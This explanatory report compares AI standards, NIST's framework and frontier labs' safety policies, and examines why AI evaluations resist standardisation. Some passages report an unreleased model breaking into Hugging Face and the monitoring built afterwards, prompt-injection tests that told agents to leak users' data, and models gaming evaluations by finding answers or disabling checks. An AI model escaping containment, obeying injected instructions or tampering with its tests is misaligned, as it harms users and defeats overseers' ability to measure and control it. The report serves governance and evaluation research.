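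To price a policy against discrimination claims, an insurer has to estimate how often the CV program will lead to a claim and how much each claim will cost. A certificate helps with this only if certified companies have fewer or cheaper claims than others. Without records of past claims, a discount for certification would be a guess. The certificate might still be useful in a dispute, as evidence that the company had taken reasonable care.

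The government has since acted on part of the plan, launching an AI assurance consortium in June 2026 with BCS, the professional body for computing, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). In its first year, the consortium is due to lay the foundations of a profession, including a code of ethics and a skills framework, according to BCS's *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance*. Under the roadmap, the consortium is also meant to work out what information assessors need. DSIT set aside £11 million for new assurance methods, particularly for highly capable AI, and planned to open the first round of applications in spring 2026.

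None of this changes a British company's obligations in the EU. If the CV company were based in Leeds and sold its program in France, it would still have to carry out the assessment the AI Act requires, whatever British certificates it held.

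## How do standards differ from voluntary safety frameworks?

A voluntary safety framework is a risk-management document that an organisation can choose to adopt. A public agency can write one for everybody, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has done, or an AI company can write one for itself. Many standards are also formally voluntary, but a recognised body has to reach agreement on a standard's text, and a law may then give it legal effect, such as the presumption of conformity. A company can adopt and later rewrite its own framework without outside approval.

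### NIST's four functions

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is for any organisation that develops or uses AI. It divides the work into four functions. "Govern" concerns the whole organisation, while "map", "measure" and "manage" mostly concern a particular system. The company that sells the CV-screening program could apply them like this:

| Function | Purpose | What the CV company might do |
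|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policies and responsibilities, and build a culture of managing risk | Decide who answers for the program's errors, and train engineers in discrimination law |
| Map | Establish the context and identify risks | Record who applies through the program and how a career gap could count against them |
| Measure | Analyse and track the risks | Estimate how many good applicants with career gaps the program rejects |
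| Manage | Decide which risks matter most and act on them | Retrain the model, add human review, or withdraw the program |

NIST splits each function into smaller outcomes, such as understanding and documenting a system's intended purpose. An organisation chooses the outcomes that suit it and decides how to reach them. Neither NIST nor the European draft prEN 18228 prescribes how much risk is acceptable. But an auditor could fail a company for skipping a step that prEN 18228 requires, whereas NIST's framework allows companies to skip outcomes.

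Legislators can still give the framework some legal weight. A 2025 Texas law gives companies a defence in some cases if they discover a violation themselves and substantially comply with NIST's companion document on generative AI or a similar recognised framework.

NIST calls the framework a living document and is preparing a revised version. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. It is not yet clear how much of the guidance on bias will also be removed. A European standard could not be changed this way, because the national standards bodies would have to vote on the revision. The CV company would have to obey discrimination law whatever NIST removed.

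### Anthropic's thresholds

AI companies' own frameworks are much narrower than national standards, focusing on the most extreme harm their models could cause. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets four capability thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). These are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. For each one, the policy lists what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it thinks every leading developer should do.

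| A model can... | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Filters, access controls, constant testing for ways round them, and security for the model | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Replace the few experts able to design new weapons of this kind | At least the same protections, applied to more uses | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with much stronger security |
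| Commit serious sabotage in organisations that rely on it | Reports on the model's abilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument that it will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research, above all AI research | Logs of all critical development work, security research, and outside review of its risk reports | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

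The research threshold has the most exact definition. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost. The company also counts the threshold as met if AI progress runs at double its normal rate, automation plausibly explains much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency:

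3 × 3 = 9

If a normal year brings a 9-fold increase, a year at double the rate brings two years of progress, which is an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), not an 18-fold one. To apply its threshold, Anthropic has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without help from AI, which nobody can observe directly. The company clarified the definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July, noting that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

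In February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now says it cannot promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

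Anthropic still commits to delaying a model that crosses the research threshold if Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all the competitors at that level have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. Neither condition applies when a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, which is a much weaker promise. Its argument about competition has some merit, since a pause by one company would not stop the others, but every company can make the same argument about its rivals.

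Anthropic's chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether a model goes ahead. If the decision depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, they need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to represent the company's public mission. The same two officers propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, with a list of the changes.

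### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model rated High could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. A model rated Critical could open up new routes to severe harm, so the safeguards must also cover its development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, company leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Changes to the framework go through the same advisory group and leadership.

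OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism. According to The Decoder, OpenAI can make such adjustments only if the overall level of risk does not increase. OpenAI itself would judge whether this condition was met.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version, these cover misuse (such as help with weapons or cyberattacks), the automation of AI research, and models that might undermine human control. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a "safety case", a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before an external launch. Google's internal governance bodies make the decision, and Google can revise the framework.

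### What happened when models reached the thresholds

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. During a test, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The company paused work on Astra, stopped about two weeks of training to prepare models for release, and put its largest training run on hold, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

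OpenAI also made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. The system samples every token (a word or part of a word) that a model produces and is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed. No such monitoring was running on the model that escaped, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

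On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed Astra's Critical rating, the company's first for any model. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could discover new security holes in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with no human directing it. The rating meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards than earlier models.

This is good evidence that a company will sometimes apply its own rules even when that is expensive. It is also evidence that the rules were out of date. OpenAI said it would rewrite the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building. The escape happened before OpenAI had rated any model Critical, so the framework might not have prevented it even if it had worked exactly as written.

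Anthropic's research threshold caused a different problem. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed part of the company's August 2026 risk report, with access to a private version and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

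On 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The announcement appeared in an amendment to its prospectus for potential investors. Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had published its view that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

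The two statements are compatible. Under the policy, Anthropic must obtain a full outside review of a risk report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the public version omits important information. But it is unclear whether that duty has begun if the company has crossed the threshold only because of models it expects to build.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. Under the policy, the company may pause whenever it thinks this appropriate and may end any pause that the policy does not require.

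### Six points of comparison

| | Standards | NIST's framework | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | A recognised standards body, by agreement | A US government agency | The company that will follow it |
| Subject | Often a product's foreseeable harms, or how an organisation works | AI risks of all kinds | A model's most extreme capabilities |
| Binding words | "Shall" marks a requirement | Outcomes to choose from | "Will", mixed with "aim", "expect" and "strive" |
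| Pass marks | Some set them, but many leave them to the provider | None | Thresholds that trigger safeguards, which the company then judges |
| Outside checking | Depends on the law or contract | None required | Reviewers the company selects, for some reports |
| Consequence of failure | Possible loss of a certificate or presumption, and penalties if the law is also broken | None by itself | Delay or more safeguards if the company follows its own rules, and criticism if it does not |

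Standards and voluntary frameworks cover such different subjects that neither can replace the other. If the CV program ran on one of Anthropic's models, the Responsible Scaling Policy would not address how the program treats career gaps, because the policy covers only catastrophic risks. prEN 18228 would lead the CV company to count wrongly rejected applicants, but it is not designed to test whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon.

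The rules also start to apply at different times. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems mainly concern systems that a provider puts on the market or into service, while company frameworks can also cover a model that nobody outside the company has used. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, starts with containing models during research, then covers testing and monitoring them in internal use, and then protecting the public. Starting this early is an advantage, since one of OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems before it was released.

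In Anthropic's safety framework, the choice of verb affects whether a commitment can be checked. The company says it "will" publish a risk report every three to six months, and anyone can check whether it did. But it calls the goals in its safety roadmap "not hard commitments", and nobody could prove that it had failed to "strongly consider" a pause. A standard that follows the ISO/IEC drafting rules can be just as vague about substance, but its readers can tell which sentences are requirements.

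A threshold in a voluntary framework also differs from a pass mark in a standard. A Chinese chatbot passes a content test if at least 90 per cent of its answers are acceptable. A model that reaches OpenAI's Critical level has instead proved more dangerous, and the company must then decide whether its safeguards are good enough. For that decision, Anthropic recommends a "strong argument" and admits that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations or safeguards will be needed.

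Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy were more specific. In October 2024, the company stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and dropped its requirement for a sixfold margin between the models it had tested and a dangerous level of capability. It argued that fixed tests could miss new risks and that the science was too immature to justify an exact margin. Both reasons are plausible, but the change made it harder for outsiders to show that Anthropic had broken its own rules.

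Under a voluntary framework, the company that has to meet a requirement can also relax it, even shortly before it applies. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its "ASL-3" security measures had to withstand. Eight days later, it announced that it had put those measures in place for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's explanation, which may well be right, was that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, so the few employees capable of stealing one made little difference to the risk.

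Standards do not always require stronger outside checks than voluntary frameworks do. When METR reviewed Anthropic, it saw far more unpublished evidence than any outsider must see before the CV program goes on sale. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company, requires the trust to approve the choice of reviewer, and lets reviewers publish criticism that does not reveal confidential information. Anthropic could redact METR's review, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. However, these arrangements exist only because Anthropic agreed to them. A separate yearly review checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its judgments about risk were right.

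Under the AI Act, a market surveillance authority can demand the CV company's technical file whether or not the company agrees, and the company can be fined if its program breaks the law. If Anthropic or OpenAI breaks a promise in a purely voluntary framework, it may suffer only damage to its reputation. A statement in a prospectus is more serious, because American investors can sue over important statements that prove false or misleading.

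### When a law requires a framework

Some governments have modeled legal duties on the companies' frameworks. GovAI names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act as laws that built on them.

Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, but the code helps them meet mandatory duties under the AI Act. Developers that do not sign have to show compliance in some other way. Independent experts drafted the code in a process run by the Commission's AI Office, with comments from companies and other groups.

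Under the code's safety chapter, developers of the most capable models must write a "Safety and Security Framework". This resembles the documents that Anthropic and OpenAI already had, but the code prescribes some of its contents. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses how the code allocates responsibility for risk. A developer must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it (managing the risks from particular models), supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate.

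The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the company must promote a healthy risk culture. An assessor could check fairly easily whether the assurance team got the computing power it asked for, but would find it much harder to establish whether employees felt able to report bad news.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. A company may change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. A previously voluntary promise can therefore become enforceable for as long as it remains in the framework.

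The law also requires the developer to describe how it incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, but it does not name a standard or require the developer to meet one. A developer could write that it had considered ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework when designing its procedures. If it wrote that it applied a particular clause to every model, it would have to do so, which gives a cautious developer a reason to choose the vaguer wording.

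The document a company can be legally held to may be separate from its better-known voluntary framework. Anthropic focuses its Responsible Scaling Policy on the risks it considers most serious and deals with SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise addresses legal duties in California and the EU, while the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of the company's own approach. When OpenAI announced the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, it listed cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks covered.

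OpenAI needs a legal document separate from its Preparedness Framework partly because California law sets a lower threshold for harm. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. A cyberattack that seriously injured 200 people could count under the California law but fall below OpenAI's threshold. If OpenAI broke a promise that appeared only in the Preparedness Framework, the attorney general would probably have a weaker case than if the same promise appeared in the legal document.

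The White House's voluntary framework for testing advanced models is the hardest to compare with a standard. According to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, the administration announced on 3 August 2026 that it had finalised the framework, but did not disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would start using it. There are good reasons to keep some test questions secret, since a company could train its model on published ones and a question about weapons might itself be dangerous, but those reasons don't apply to every metric and pass mark. Without the metrics and pass marks, a buyer would not know what a model had to do to pass the tests.

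### The case for each

The best argument for company frameworks is that a company can act on a new danger as soon as it finds one. OpenAI's stricter monitoring already covered Astra's use of tools on 7 August 2026, eleven days before the company announced the rewrite of its framework. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, while JTC 21 released one draft on risk management for comment. Companies also know things about unreleased models that no standards committee could know. Their frameworks cover AI that automates its own development, whereas China's regulators removed the passage on self-copying and self-modifying AI when they turned their generative AI document into a national standard.

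A company's ability to change its voluntary framework quickly is less valuable if it uses a change to excuse a failure. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and its new policy extended the interval to six months (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic said that the extra days had produced better evaluations and that the longer interval would prevent rushed work. The delay was trivial, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing it. But if a standard had set the deadline, Anthropic would have had to persuade other people that six months was safe.

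A standard backed by law would also address Anthropic's stated reason for weakening its pause commitment. If every leading developer had to meet the same requirement before training a more dangerous model, a careful company would not fall behind by meeting it. This would work only if the requirement were enforced and covered all the important competitors, including those in other countries. If the standard were voluntary and the most reckless company ignored it, companies that followed it could still fall behind.

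Standards and voluntary frameworks can be combined. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must make such safety arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. It suggests that standards bodies and auditors could review the arguments until governments set up this system. The developer would contribute its knowledge of the model but would no longer make the final decision on whether the model was safe enough. To treat companies equally, reviewers would need to agree on what counts as good evidence, and Anthropic concedes that developers' views of a good risk assessment may differ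 widely.

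## Why is it hard to standardise the evaluation of AI systems?

AI evaluations are hard to standardise because two laboratories testing the same system may get quite different results, and even a result they agree on may have little to do with the property a law requires. A strength test for steel, by contrast, is easy to write into a standard because two laboratories that pull identical bars until they break will report nearly the same strength, and a builder knows what the number means for a bridge.

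Much of the evidence comes from government institutes that have tested the same models together. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members have run three joint testing exercises, mainly to compare methods rather than models.

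| Exercise | Systems | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | One open model, Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension and a test in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | About 700 prompts on five kinds of harm, in up to ten languages |
| July 2025 | Two models acting as agents, and two open models attempting hacking tasks | 156 tasks on fraud and data leaks in each of nine languages, and 119 hacking tasks |

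*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, gives the date of the second joint testing exercise. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests in the third exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

The network's first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and mark the answers automatically. It does not cover tests of agents, safeguards or how likely a model is to misbehave, although many trustworthiness requirements concern these things.

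### A score may not measure the required property

The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness. The company that sells the CV-screening program can count how often typing errors change the program's decisions, but someone still has to argue that this count is good evidence of robustness in the Act's sense. A test is valid to the extent that such an argument holds.

*Bridging the AI Trustworthiness Gap between Functions and Norms* (Di Scala, Lathouwers and van Bekkum, 2025) attributes the problem to a gap between engineering descriptions and regulations. Engineers describe what each part of a system does, such as ranking items or detecting objects, while regulations set out principles such as transparency, and few documents connect the two. Developers already had trouble implementing the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in software, and Di Scala and colleagues expect similar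 problems with the AI Act.

 

Di Scala and colleagues propose a shared vocabulary as a remedy. In it, each component of a system performs a function, and each function supports, harms or possibly affects a principle. A recommender, for example, might support robustness by giving consistent results but worsen bias by favouring items that are already popular. The CV company could use the vocabulary to record the link between ranking applicants and bias before choosing a metric, but it would still have to decide whether to compare selection rates or recall. They also warn against using the vocabulary as a stamp of approval. The vocabulary is still an initial design and needs testing on real systems.

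The joint exercises show how a score can mislead. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, in which some harmless tasks led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden malicious instruction, such as an order to send the user's private data to a stranger. The agent passed if it did the task and the attack failed. One agent's pass rate on leaks of sensitive information was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English, but this may not mean that it was safer in Farsi. The Canadian team that examined the Farsi results saw many more failed tool calls than in English, and suspected that the agents were too incompetent in Farsi to carry out the attacker's instructions. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

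A test prompt can also be valid in one country but not in another. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second exercise tested whether models would help people infringe copyright. One prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so a helpful answer would not infringe copyright there.

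The best available remedy is to make evaluators write down their argument for a test before they run it. NAAIMES tells them to define the property precisely, state what the test leaves out, measure separate abilities separately and justify the choice of tasks. It also warns that automatic marking can lead evaluators to favour properties that are easy to score by machine. An auditor can check that the argument exists and an expert can challenge it, but neither can confirm from the document alone that systems with good scores have fewer problems in use. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (Tiedrich, 2026) cites the International AI Safety Report's conclusion that current evaluations often fail to predict how systems perform in the real world.

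### The same model with different scores

In the first joint exercise, the British, American and Singaporean institutes ran one model through the same public tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported these scores:

| Institute | Mathematics, at first | Mathematics, after debugging | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
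| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The institutes' mathematics scores initially differed by more than 5 points. When the institutes compared their code and logs, they found that their software extracted the model's final answers in different ways and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After they resolved these differences, the scores nearly agreed.

The reading scores differed because the institutes gave the model different instructions. The American team told it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, while the other two used basic ones. With a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed in the United States and failed in Britain and Singapore. The British and American margins of error were 0.4 and 0.3 points, far too small to explain the 9.4-point gap. Those margins measured only chance variation within one set-up, so a standard that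 required only a margin of error could make a result look much more certain than it is.

The newest models show the same effect. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test in which a model must work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. According to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in November 2026 with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with the standard one.

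The 100 per cent score is useful for judging the risk of misuse, because a determined attacker can also spend weeks adapting the set-up, while the 70.3 per cent score is useful to a customer who will plug the model into ordinary software. NAAIMES recommends marking every model's answers in the same way, but lets evaluators vary the instructions and settings to find out the most a model can do. A standard could require both scores, with a description of the set-up used for each.

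Adapting the set-up also carries a risk, because an evaluator who keeps adjusting the instructions until the score rises may end up with instructions that work well only on those questions. The guidance recommends splitting the questions into three separate groups: a handful for exploring, 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting the set-up, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. With 1,000 questions, that might leave 245 for the final test, and a score of 80 per cent would then have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, twice as wide as with all 1,000. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with plenty of questions can keep a larger share for the final score.

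Results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. In the third exercise, each model had ten attempts at each of 79 hacking tasks from the Intercode collection. One model solved 45 of the tasks on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so on 39. If a model solves a task on 20 per cent of attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. The 89 per cent figure is relevant to a hacker, who needs to get in only once, while the 20 per cent figure is relevant to a company that relies on the model to do a job correctly every time.

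Some test settings matter less than others. Seah and colleagues found no significant effect from rewording the agents' instructions or removing one of their tools. Models solved almost no extra tasks when the amount of text they could process was doubled from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens. Raising the temperature, which makes output more random, hurt one model but not the other. The researchers suggest trying several settings on a few tasks before a full test. These results come from only two models, so they are not enough to conclude that wording never matters, particularly given the reading test in the first exercise.

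Bisconti and Galisai argue that laboratories should look for stable measurements across repeated runs instead of expecting identical output. Under their proposal, the laboratory measures a baseline with all conditions fixed, then changes the conditions in ways that might occur in use and reports how much the result changes. The provider could supply a ready-made software environment so that another laboratory can repeat the test. This seems the right approach, provided that the standard also states which conditions to change, because otherwise a provider could vary only the harmless ones.

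### Markers disagree

The score for a free-text answer also depends on who or what marks it. In the second exercise, an AI judge and human markers disagreed on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. The disagreement rate was above 5 per cent in six of the ten languages.

The judge's most common mistake was accepting answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named person and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test required and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human marker rejected it because the details seemed to encourage the test.

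Disagreement was higher for agents, where a marker has to follow a series of actions. In the third exercise, one judge disagreed with people in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. Some agents started a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. People usually failed these agents because they had started the task, while some judges passed them because they had not finished it.

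An evaluator can partly correct for this. Suppose the AI judge passes 58 per cent of 10,000 answers. People then mark a random 500 of them, and on those the judge's pass rate is 12 percentage points higher than theirs. Subtracting the 12 points gives an estimated pass rate of 46 per cent. NAAIMES mentions a statistical method of this kind, called prediction-powered inference, and recommends always checking automatic marks against a representative sample of human ones.

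The correction is only as reliable as the human marks, and Vij and colleagues report that people sometimes changed their judgments when they saw a prompt again. Clearer rules would help with cases such as the paused agent, because a committee can decide whether starting a malicious task counts as a failure, but they would help less when two cultures disagree about what is harmful.

### Tests wear out

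When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all its environments and the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. By November, one model had scored 100 per cent. No model could have met a pass mark of 20 per cent in March, but by November it would have been too easy for the best ones. European standards take much longer to develop, and the first one cited for the AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's request.

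A test can lose its value because models improve, but also because developers train a model on the questions, either deliberately or because the questions are on the internet. Models can also cheat during the test. The guidance lists cases in which they searched for the answers online, found solution files that the testers had left behind, or disabled checks that their work was failing. Both training on the questions and cheating raise the score without showing that the model has the ability being tested.

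A standard can deal with ageing by fixing the procedure and leaving the questions replaceable. China's standard for generative AI services already does something similar, but it lets the company write the questions. A stronger version might have these rules:

- The standard lists the abilities or risks to test and the share of questions for each.
- An independent body writes the questions, keeps the current set private and gives each set a version number.
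- The body retires a set when the best systems all score close to the maximum, or when there is evidence that questions have leaked.
- Every result names the version of the set.

Raza and colleagues propose a threshold for contamination, the extent to which a model has already seen the test. If their measure of contamination reaches 0.40, the result is void and the evaluator reports the ability being tested as not measured. This is better than recording a zero, which would look like a failure by the model.

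New questions can be harder than the old ones, so the body also has to work out how scores on the two sets compare. Suppose an unchanged copy of a chatbot scores 92 per cent on the old questions and 86 per cent on the new. The chatbot has not become worse, so the new questions must be harder for it. If the pass mark stayed at 90, the same chatbot would pass the old test and fail the new one. The body could run several unchanged models on both sets and adjust the pass mark accordingly. This works until all of the old models are so weak that the body can learn little about the newest ones from their scores.

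Keeping questions private makes them harder for outsiders to criticise, and an outsider found the flaw in the Eliot prompt. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, summarises a Canadian proposal to publish an evaluation's purpose and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as questions about chemical weapons. The original Canadian post, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, states that the aim is to give readers enough information to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. For private questions, that could mean publishing retired question sets and letting independent experts inspect the current set in confidence.

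### Models with many purposes, and agents with tools

A tester evaluating a program that screens CVs can at least start with job applications, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose to suggest where to start. The same model might draft a poem, diagnose a rash or handle a shop's refunds, and a good result on one use is weak evidence about another.

Agents are even harder to evaluate in a standard way, because their behaviour depends on the tools and information available to them. The online retailer's customer-service agent is far more dangerous if it can open every customer's record. Testing the model alone would miss this difference, because the model is the same either way.

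The third joint exercise suggests that good behaviour in conversation does not fully carry over to action. Human markers passed the two agents on about 46 and 23 per cent of tasks on average, whereas the chat models in the second exercise gave acceptable answers 85.1 and 73.7 per cent of the time. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the size of the drop means little. The agents' scores also mixed safety with competence, since an agent could fail a harmless task for using a tool incorrectly.

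The simulated environments caused some of the failures. A simulated version of GitHub's search tool did not accept search terms that work on the real site, and agents kept using them. In the hacking tests, a keyword search found signs of faulty test machines, such as missing files, in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. The tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have lowered the scores. Seah and colleagues recommend checking that every task is possible before drawing conclusions from a failure.

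No laboratory can test an agent with every combination of tools, permissions and data. Ten optional tools can be combined in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. Running the exercise's 156 tasks once with each combination would take 159,744 runs, and varying the tools' permissions or the data behind them would require even more.

Singapore has tried testing particular applications of AI. In its Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, paired companies that used generative AI with specialist testing firms. The foundation concluded that ready-made test data rarely suited a particular application, and that testers often needed to examine an application's intermediate steps as well as its final output.

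A later post by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, which UK AISI summarises, sets out a similar approach for whole systems. The tester identifies the relevant risks, builds a realistic environment and representative data, and measures both the outcome and how the system reached it. For the retailer, the tester could fill a copy of the order database with invented customers. They would then check whether the agent revealed another customer's address, and whether it opened another customer's record without revealing anything, a near miss that the conversation would not show.

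Such a test gives the retailer good evidence, but a buyer could not easily compare its result with that of a bank's agent, which has different risks and tools. A standard could still prescribe the steps and the form of the report. Bisconti and Galisai suggest publishing a list of the functions the evaluation covered and a list of the interactions that remain untested, and the second list may be more useful for an agent. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the network's members agree on the need to evaluate whole systems but not yet on the best way to do it. Agents are the next subject for the network's guidance.

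### When does an update make an old assessment void?

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system has to repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Applying this definition requires a lot of judgment, because the provider may have to test the new version to find out whether compliance has changed.

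*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (Ferrario, 2026) treats this difficulty as a question about when a system remains the same system. In its main example, a hospital uses AI to rank emergency patients as high or low priority. After an outbreak of a respiratory disease, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds limits on differences between age groups and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers also make changes. Accuracy stays stable, but the explanations become so alike that doctors can no longer use them when talking to families. The provider insists that the system is the same, while many doctors want a full reassessment.

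Under Ferrario's test, an updated system is the same only if it has the same function, the same commitments (on accuracy, fairness, explanations and so on), and the same level of performance against them. Unless the original documents had provided for the changes, the hospital's system fails because the new fairness limits and explanations alter its commitments. The example is a good argument against relying on accuracy alone.

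"The same level" is too strict if taken literally, though. If a provider made its system fairer, the result would count as a new system and the provider might have to pay for a new assessment, which gives it a reason not to fix faults. The test also requires combining many commitments into one overall level, and somebody would have to decide how much weight each commitment gets. A workable rule needs tolerances, probably a separate one for each commitment.

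Bisconti and Galisai propose that providers decide in advance which changes will trigger a new evaluation. They also separate what a company can monitor continuously from what needs periodic tests or a formal reassessment. The CV company's rule might look like this:

| Change | Response |
|---|---|
| New colours in the recruiter's screen | Record the change |
| Monthly retraining by the same method | Repeat the fixed tests and compare the results with set limits |
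| Ability to read a third language | Test that language and review the risks it affects |
| Sale of the program for choosing whom to lay off | Carry out a new assessment, because the purpose has changed |

The comparison in the second row must be with the version the company originally assessed. If the rule instead allowed each update to reduce recall by up to 0.01 from the previous version, a program that started at 0.80 could fall to 0.68 after twelve monthly updates without breaking the rule.

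Some changes happen without the CV company's knowledge. If its program relies on another company's language model, the supplier may switch to a compressed version or change how much text the model can take in. NAAIMES warns that such changes can alter behaviour in ways that are hard to spot in average scores. Running a short set of fixed questions every day would give the CV company some warning, and a contract could require the supplier to announce changes.

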